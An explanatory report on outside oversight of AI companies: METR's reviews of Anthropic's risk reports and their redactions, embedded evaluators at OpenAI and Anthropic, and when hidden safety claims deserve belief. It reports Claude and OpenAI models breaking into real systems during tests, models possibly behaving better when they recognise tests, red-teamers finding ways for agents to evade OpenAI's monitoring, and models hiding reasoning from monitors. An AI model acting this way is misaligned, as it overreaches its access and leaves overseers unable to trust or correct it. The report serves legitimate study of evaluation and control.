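METR wrote the November review as part of a longer study, for which some of its staff worked inside Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Readers can examine part of the basis for this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a dramatic one, so METR also used other evidence, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were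 improving and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic did not let METR describe the key parts of that evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic alone decided what to redact, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR used this right to print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. METR conceded that readers still have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

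METR saw little in October and far more in November, but Anthropic removed most of the important material from the November review, having removed nothing from the October one. Better access improved METR's own judgement, but it also meant readers had to take a larger share of the argument on trust.

METR has been open about its weak position in disputes over redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admitted that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies had affected how hard it resisted their redactions. In November it noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

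### Five reviews and what they changed

METR has now reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about risk:

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's comment on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Redactions justified on balance |
| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several supporting claims weak |
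| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Yes, because of other evidence | Evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment, as of July | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, as of July | Yes | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion every time, while its complaints about the evidence grew. A sceptic could take this as a sign that METR was a friendly reviewer, but an honest reviewer would have produced the same record if the risk really was low and Anthropic kept making a poor case for that.

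METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers saw drafts with and without the redactions, so they could judge whether each cut was reasonable. They did this again in March, when Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version.

In the March review, METR (2026) worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It said it was more confident in its agreement because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

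The May review relied even more on outside evidence. METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. Anthropic's evidence included a small survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer matters in a small survey, and readers can catch a mistake like this only if they can see the responses.

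In both of these reviews, METR's agreement relied a good deal on the model's public record. The August 2026 report also covers unreleased models, which have no public record, so the quality of the private evidence matters more.

Anthropic revised both of the reports that METR criticised that spring. METR reviewed the revisions too, but it recommends reading its reviews of the originals, which record what Anthropic first got wrong. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds the main problem in the research report, which is that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

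Two features of the August report match METR's earlier complaints. In May METR objected that Anthropic was overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By August Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research and was reporting how much AI sped up its work. Anthropic also now lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It may have had other reasons for these changes, but METR had asked for work on both problems.

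METR's review affected the evidence most clearly by leading Anthropic to discover an incident it had overlooked. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

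Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about this incident when they judged the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February and March. Knowing about it might not have changed their conclusions, because the testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a reviewer would have wanted to see it, and even full access to Anthropic's report would not have revealed it, because Anthropic had missed it.

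### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in a personal essay in September 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra considers companies' statements about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove, and wants reviewers to concentrate on producing new evidence instead of certifying what companies claim. Other scientists would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but Cotra argued that they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

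Cotra gives three reasons. First, companies would learn in detail how their competitors handle safety problems. Public reports are their main source for this, because they rarely share such details privately, for legal and social reasons. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them like everyone else, but they have much less to gain than company employees from faster AI development. Third, the public could judge the evaluators, because a careless or overly friendly investigation is much harder to hide when the evidence is published than when only the verdict is.

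The third reason is the best answer to Gyges. METR can't easily undo its social ties, but they matter less if readers can check its reasoning. The first reason conflicts with Anthropic's explanation for its November redactions, that the material could help other developers go faster. A detailed account of how a company trains and monitors its models could teach a competitor to do the same work more safely, but it could also just help the competitor do it more quickly.

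METR doesn't fully meet Cotra's standard either. In August it published an investigation of how OpenAI's models had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Cotra acknowledges that the report describes METR's methods but leaves out its prompts and code, and says that limited staff time and the need to protect companies' intellectual property rule out perfect transparency. Cotra also says that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". That may be true of the evidence in the report, but not of how METR found it. If an AI model helped to search the records, the prompts partly determined what METR noticed and missed. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

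### When a verdict alone is better than nothing

Working instructions for making a pathogen are too dangerous to publish, and the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring may be too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company should show evaluators safety information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and let them publish their conclusions. A verdict from a competent reviewer is clearly better than having nobody outside the company see the evidence.

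Compulsory publication could also discourage companies from looking for problems. METR raised this possibility in a June 2025 note on what companies should disclose. According to PulseAugur's summary of the note, METR suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

Cotra's reasons are also weaker for hazardous evidence. Companies don't need each other's pathogen questions to learn good safety practice, and outside scientists can debate safety standards without them. The evaluators still need to be judged, but a second team with the same access could meet much of that need by reading the evidence separately and publishing its own verdict.

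Reviewers can also report more than a yes-or-no verdict. In October METR told readers which way the withheld examples had moved its opinion, but didn't describe them. This corrected the impression left by the public report without helping attackers. Reviewers could routinely state how confident they are, whether they disagreed among themselves, and whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the public evidence.

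This defence justifies withholding dangerous information much better than it justifies withholding commercial secrets, which were at issue in November. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is partly a safety argument if racing between companies is dangerous. But Anthropic also profits from keeping its methods secret, and it alone decided to withhold the details. A government institute with no product to sell could decide such cases more credibly.

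### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

A reviewer can be right and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that AI companies act on outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, and the team narrowed them down:

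| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company | 211 |
| Met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Had no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies had visibly responded to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. A response counted only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and publicly credited the finding. The team found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

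The 86% without a response probably overstates how often companies ignored a problem. A company counts as unresponsive if it fixes a flaw quietly or announces a fix without saying who found the flaw. Companies have reason to do both, because crediting an outside critic means admitting that their own testing missed something. Revising a risk report, as Anthropic did after METR's criticism, also seems not to count as a response, because it changes the argument rather than the model or its safeguards.

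But if most of the fixes are unannounced, outsiders can't distinguish a company that repairs its mistakes from one that ignores them. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal rules on access, responses, repairs and follow-up checks. METR has no such rules to rely on, so when it told Anthropic in May that a report did not support its conclusion, Anthropic was free to revise the report or leave the conclusion as it was.

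## Outside evaluators inside the AI companies

In October METR had to judge Anthropic's safety from a report Anthropic had written. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine the records behind such a report. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving this access in October, and OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, on narrower terms.

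### From the summer's incidents to September's promises

Outsiders had mostly tested models remotely, often shortly before release. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed the weakness of this arrangement, because the models involved were internal. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere staff use it.

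*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two short visits that evaluators had already made. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the break-in, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

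In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

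On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. They wanted companies to admit several independent organisations, give them the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, let them publish their evidence and protect them from retaliation. Some signatories had an interest in better access because they work for Transluce and METR, which would do the evaluating. But the conditions would also bar evaluators from taking payment that depended on their findings or doing other significant business with the company.

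### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Further details come from the assessors and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
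| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, and training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

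None of the four will check a claim about biological weapons or hacking ability. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, did include such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to find out whether its safeguards stop a model from making people more capable of cyber or biological attacks. But the first phase concentrates on how models behave during training and inside the company. It could show that a dangerous model is badly monitored, but it won't show whether OpenAI has measured the danger correctly.

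Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment for its assessment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. Goodfire is less like an auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

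Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can therefore use an employee's tip to decide what to investigate, but can rarely use the tip by itself as evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

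Transluce works under a tighter restriction. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. If Transluce saw one of these models do something like the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but not the public.

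### The terms and the promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

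OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with them, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and calls the assessors credible, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from the stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

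The critics are right about the promise, but the agreements still greatly increase outside scrutiny. Apollo's team alone will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, some 35 times as much time as METR spent on its first visit to Anthropic. Assessors with limited access can also find real problems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from Redwood. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. Restrictions matter more when assessors find nothing, because the evidence may have been in a message they couldn't read.

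Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. This access seems closer to what the two chief executives promised than the access in OpenAI's agreements. But an evaluator with access may still be restricted in what it can publish. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November review, for example. Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator because it formed a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which the signatories of the September letter would probably count as significant commercial business.

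Google and Meta have so far given outside evaluators less access. Both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's exercise of February and March 2026, in which METR could use the four companies' most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

### Testing a company's claims

An evaluator with wide access still has to decide what to look for. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from the company's safety claims. The company makes a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it and reports the result publicly. OpenAI's definition of a safety claim is compatible with this approach. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and wants each claim to state the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits.

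A company could choose only claims it knew it could defend. Apollo limits this by naming four claims that every developer must be able to make, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. The second column gives an example of a finding that would count against each claim:

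| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A training task that rewarded the model for evading a monitor |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion | A test in which the model repeatedly tries it |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One transcript of an attempt |
| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | A planted example that the monitors miss |

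The first three are claims that something is absent, and a search that finds nothing cannot fully establish them. The third is especially hard to verify because there is so much to read. After searching about 481 million transcripts for hacking incidents, Anthropic knew of four. If each incident had been in a single transcript, someone reading at random would have had to read 53% of the collection to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Evaluators therefore need to search the whole collection with their own tools, because they would learn little about rare events from a sample chosen by the company, or even from a random one.

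The fourth claim supports the third. If a model can hide its reasoning from the monitors, finding nothing in the monitoring record is weak evidence that it never attempted anything. Planted examples help test the monitors, but a more capable model might hide its reasoning in ways that are harder to detect than those examples.

Apollo is now applying this design in a pilot at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. That right lets Apollo report that it could not test a claim, so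 that readers won't mistake the lack of a finding for reassurance.

### What makes an audit adversarial

An audit is adversarial if the auditor can look for things the company would rather nobody found. The auditor needs some independence from the company but doesn't have to be hostile to it.

The auditor has to be able to choose the tests. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI within one training run. This is OpenAI's largest run so far, so the company can't have picked it just because it was small and trouble-free. Transluce may bring some of its own tests, but otherwise reviews a selection of OpenAI's. It can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

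The clearest improvement on earlier reviews is that METR will have the records of the run itself, not just the company's account of it. But records of what a model did don't show why the company did not notice, which employees often know. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

Outside evaluators mostly lack protection from dismissal. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are short-term, and OpenAI decides whether to renew them. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, not for their opinions. By contrast, US nuclear regulations require plant operators to give the government's resident inspectors free office space and the same unfettered access as regular employees. An operator that dislikes an inspector's findings can't end the arrangement. Charnock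 and colleagues list similar on-site inspections in banking, meat production and drug manufacturing.

An auditor also needs the right to publish a negative finding. Apollo has this right in principle, but if OpenAI redacts the evidence, readers have to take the finding on trust. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They also want detailed reports at least every quarter and continuous access, because a company can change its models and monitoring soon after a six-week visit ends. The company would have to publish which recommendations it accepts. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce give both the right to explain how redactions affected their work, but neither agreement provides continuous access.

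### Levels of assurance and access

Readers who are told that an outside group "audited" a model can't easily tell whether that meant a two-day test or a year of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The lowest, AAL-1, consists of time-limited audits of particular systems and is close to the outside testing that companies already allowed. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

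Access is a separate matter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also from January 2026, proposes three levels:

- AL1: evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, with minimal information about it
- AL2: they can see or adjust some of what lies behind the answers, and have substantial information
- AL3: they have full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information

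Goodfire's work on model internals suggests that it had the third level of model access, and Transluce's access to unedited reasoning is closer to the second. The visits by Apollo and Transluce still seem nearer the bottom than the top of the assurance scale, because they are short and OpenAI controls how much access they get. The two scales should appear together, because an evaluator with complete access to a model could still learn nothing about a test that the company failed to mention.

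### Laws that require audits

The strongest legal requirement that Charnock and colleagues identify is in Illinois's SB 315, under which large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. Among other things, that section requires them to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor could probably find that a company had complied even if it had wrongly claimed that a model lacked a dangerous capability, because complying with the law is different from being right about a model.

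The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to testing the claims. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, and the code makes exceptions, including for a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Illinois audit and the European tests could both take place outside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to admit embedded evaluators and could withdraw that access.

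### Few evaluators, with ties to the companies

METR's small staff is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it misses a type of problem at one company, it may well miss it at the other. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to let in several organisations and allow them to say where they disagree. OpenAI has chosen four but given them mostly different subjects, so there will be few results to compare.

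The evaluators also have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Transluce will use this standard to report its working conditions. The standard's employment question covers only work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers don't count. In METR's November study, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer on the form was "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

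That example comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than the form required. A question about the past few years and any talks about a job would easily close the gap. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so the company may already ask for more than the standard requires.

Bak-Coleman also cites Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not disqualify Goodfire. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might welcome bad news about it, so the investment could bias Goodfire's work in the opposite direction from the job talks.

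Even with a longer form, evaluators would still depend on future access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both remain free to refuse. The letter's signatories want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Those measures would keep an evaluator in business, but only a law or a binding contract could require the company to keep giving it access.

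## When it is reasonable to believe a claim that outsiders cannot check

Even if a law guaranteed evaluators full access to AI companies, nearly everyone else would have to take the evaluators' word for what they found. Scientists also constantly rely on work they cannot check, as the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985).

### Trusting people who have the evidence

Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team needed about 50 person-years to prepare the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. It then split into five groups, which searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

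Hardwig concludes that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as there are good reasons to think someone else has it. He accepts some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, such as the expert's stake in the answer, dishonesty or wish to protect colleagues. But he thinks these grounds matter much less between scientists than for the public, because scientists can test a biased colleague's arguments.

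A virologist who can't see a company's test questions or scoring rubric loses that protection and, like a layperson, has to consider the company's motives. The 99 physicists could at least question one another, and one of them expected another group to have a better measurement within three years. Hardwig's argument therefore gives us good reason to trust ordinary science but weaker reason to trust a secret claim.

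Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, and some of them survive secrecy better than others:

| Evidence about an expert | What is left of it when the work is secret |
|---|---|
| Arguments for the expert's view and against rival views | Little. Critics can find bad reasoning but can't rebut evidence they haven't seen |
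| Agreement from other experts | Only the agreement of those who saw the evidence or ran their own test |
| Credentials and other experts' opinion of the person | All of it, but it concerns the person, not the claim |
| Interests and biases | Most of it, since funding and business ties are often public |
| Track record | As much as outsiders can eventually check |

Readers can consider a source's interests even when they can't see its data. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study better drugs, so this doesn't prove that any particular study was biased, but it is a reason to give a favourable company study less weight.

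Another expert's agreement with a claim is further evidence for it only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond his own opinion, because they would have agreed with him just as readily if he had been wrong.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that judging experts' reliability will dependably give laypeople better-justified beliefs. That may be too pessimistic when an expert's track record is public, but the doubt is reasonable for secret claims, because outsiders lack most of the signs that would help them judge reliability. Companies and governments can help more by changing what they let outsiders see than readers can by judging character more carefully.

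### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The numbers in this example are only illustrative:

1. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.
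2. The company announces that the model has it. The reader thinks that such an announcement is three times likelier if the claim is true. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.
3. An outside team confirms the claim with a test of its own. The team would confirm a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so the ratio is 8. The odds rise to 0.75 × 8 = 6, or 86%.
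4. Suppose instead that the team reuses the company's method. It will then repeat some of the company's mistakes, and might confirm a false claim 40% of the time. The ratio is only 2, and the odds rise to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, or 60%.

If a hundred newspapers repeat the announcement without checking it, they are like the guru's followers. The ratio is 1, so the reader should stay at 43%.

A test that fails to confirm the claim is also more informative if the team used its own method. The probability that the claim is true then falls from 43% to 14%, compared with 20% if the team reused the company's method.

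The starting figure also matters. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 56% after both the announcement and the independent test, so two reasonable people can see the same evidence and disagree. The figure of three for the announcement is also open to dispute. If the company would have been equally likely to make the announcement if the claim were false, the ratio is 1 and the reader should still be at 20%. To estimate the ratio, a reader has to ask what the company stood to gain from the announcement.

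### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to reassure

A company can profit from saying that its model is dangerous. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who call Anthropic's warnings scare-mongering for marketing. It notes that Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, only two months after announcing Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it said Mythos was too dangerous to release.

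Neither fact is strong evidence that the warning was false. Investors would also have paid more for Anthropic if the warning was true, since a model that finds thousands of software flaws is valuable. The later release fits Anthropic's explanation that it was waiting for better safeguards, but as recently as May it had said that no company had strong enough ones. Either Anthropic improved its safeguards quickly or it had overstated the difficulty. Marcus does establish that a company could have a financial reason to issue such a warning.

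Alarm can also bring regulation. That may help a large company if the rules cost its smaller rivals more, but hoping for regulation is risky. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models.

The incentives to reassure are at least as strong, since a reassuring result lets a company release its model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Government laboratories face similar incentives. Goldman warns that a whole research community may habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders when it competes for funding, and critics said much the same about the X-ray laser.

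A company may gain from overstating how well its model hacks, which interests customers who want to find flaws in their own systems, and from understating how often the model disobeys. Readers therefore can't be equally skeptical of everything the company says. It is more useful to ask how much the speaker would gain from making each claim if it were false.

### When silence should count against a speaker

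Companies also choose what to leave out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why leaving things out can backfire, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can label the box vaguely or leave it blank, but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later.

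If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. Sellers who expect buyers to think this way will label every box with the true number.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but not misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the salesman hides is very unfavourable. This result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing.

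The first condition does not hold when the hazard is real. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which a manager pays a cost for publishing. Silence may then mean that the news is bad, or good but not good enough to be worth the cost. The higher the cost, the better the news a manager will withhold.

Suppose that in the apple example every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that labelling a box costs the seller the price of ten apples. Only sellers with more than 20 apples then gain by labelling, so buyers should expect about ten apples in a blank box, not zero. If labelling costs as much as 40 apples, they should expect about 40. If it costs as much as 50 or more, nobody labels anything, and buyers learn nothing from a blank box.

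Publishing pathogen questions or working exploits can be dangerous, so readers should infer little from a company's refusal to do so. But they should infer a good deal when a company leaves out harmless details, such as how many attempts it allowed a model or what an error bar means.

Between these extremes, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* ranks what companies might reveal about their safeguards to outside evaluators. A list of the safeguards in use gives attackers little help. Figures on how well a filter classifies requests reveal more, and the filter's exact thresholds, weights and training data could help someone get past it. Readers can use the same ranking to judge what a company withholds. In Wan and colleagues' survey, only three of 13 companies disclosed any evaluation of how well their safeguards work. The other ten companies'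 failure to do so should count against them, because Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI showed that a company can publish something of the kind.

Verrecchia's model assumes that the cost of publishing doesn't depend on what the manager knows. But the harm from publishing evidence about dangerous capabilities often depends on what the evidence shows. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen is much more hazardous than one in which it gives useless advice. The hazard is therefore a better reason for withholding evidence that a model is dangerous than for withholding evidence that it is safe. It is still some reason to withhold evidence of safety, because the questions may be sensitive and an almost correct answer could help an expert.

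Milgrom's other condition fails if the public doesn't know that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues describe a contract clause that would fix this. The developer could block publication of an evaluator's findings, but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. Readers would then know that a report existed and that the developer had blocked its publication. They couldn't be sure why, but the developer would have more to lose by burying an embarrassing report.

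Even visible silence has an effect only if people notice what it implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI companies' reports rarely get such feedback, which may be one reason companies can stay silent about harmless details without losing much.

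### Ten claims compared

The table lists ten claims that depended on hidden evidence. It omits the plan for confidential review at NeurIPS because nobody has used that plan on a real claim.

| Claim | What was hidden | Who could check | Could anyone later show it to be false? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws | The model and most of the flaws | Outside firms, maintainers, and anyone once Anthropic reveals a flaw | Yes for flaws in the public ledger, no for those in partners' own software | Many flaws are real; the number of serious ones is uncertain |
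| GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network | The test network | The UK's AI Security Institute | Only the institute can rerun the test | Holds so far, and another private test found a similar improvement |
| Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons | Grading rubric, attack scenarios, some results | Testers whom Anthropic chose | Hardly, because it claims only a possibility | Unsettled |
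| Bird flu can spread through the air between ferrets | The methods, for some months | An advisory board and a WHO group | Yes, after publication | Held up |
| No existing antitoxin stops botulinum toxin type H | The bacteria and the gene sequence | Nobody outside California until 2014 | Yes, once other laboratories had the bacteria | Largely wrong |
| A drug-design program invented molecules deadlier than VX | The molecules | Reviewers, for the method only | Only by making the molecules | The search is credible; the toxicity is unknown |
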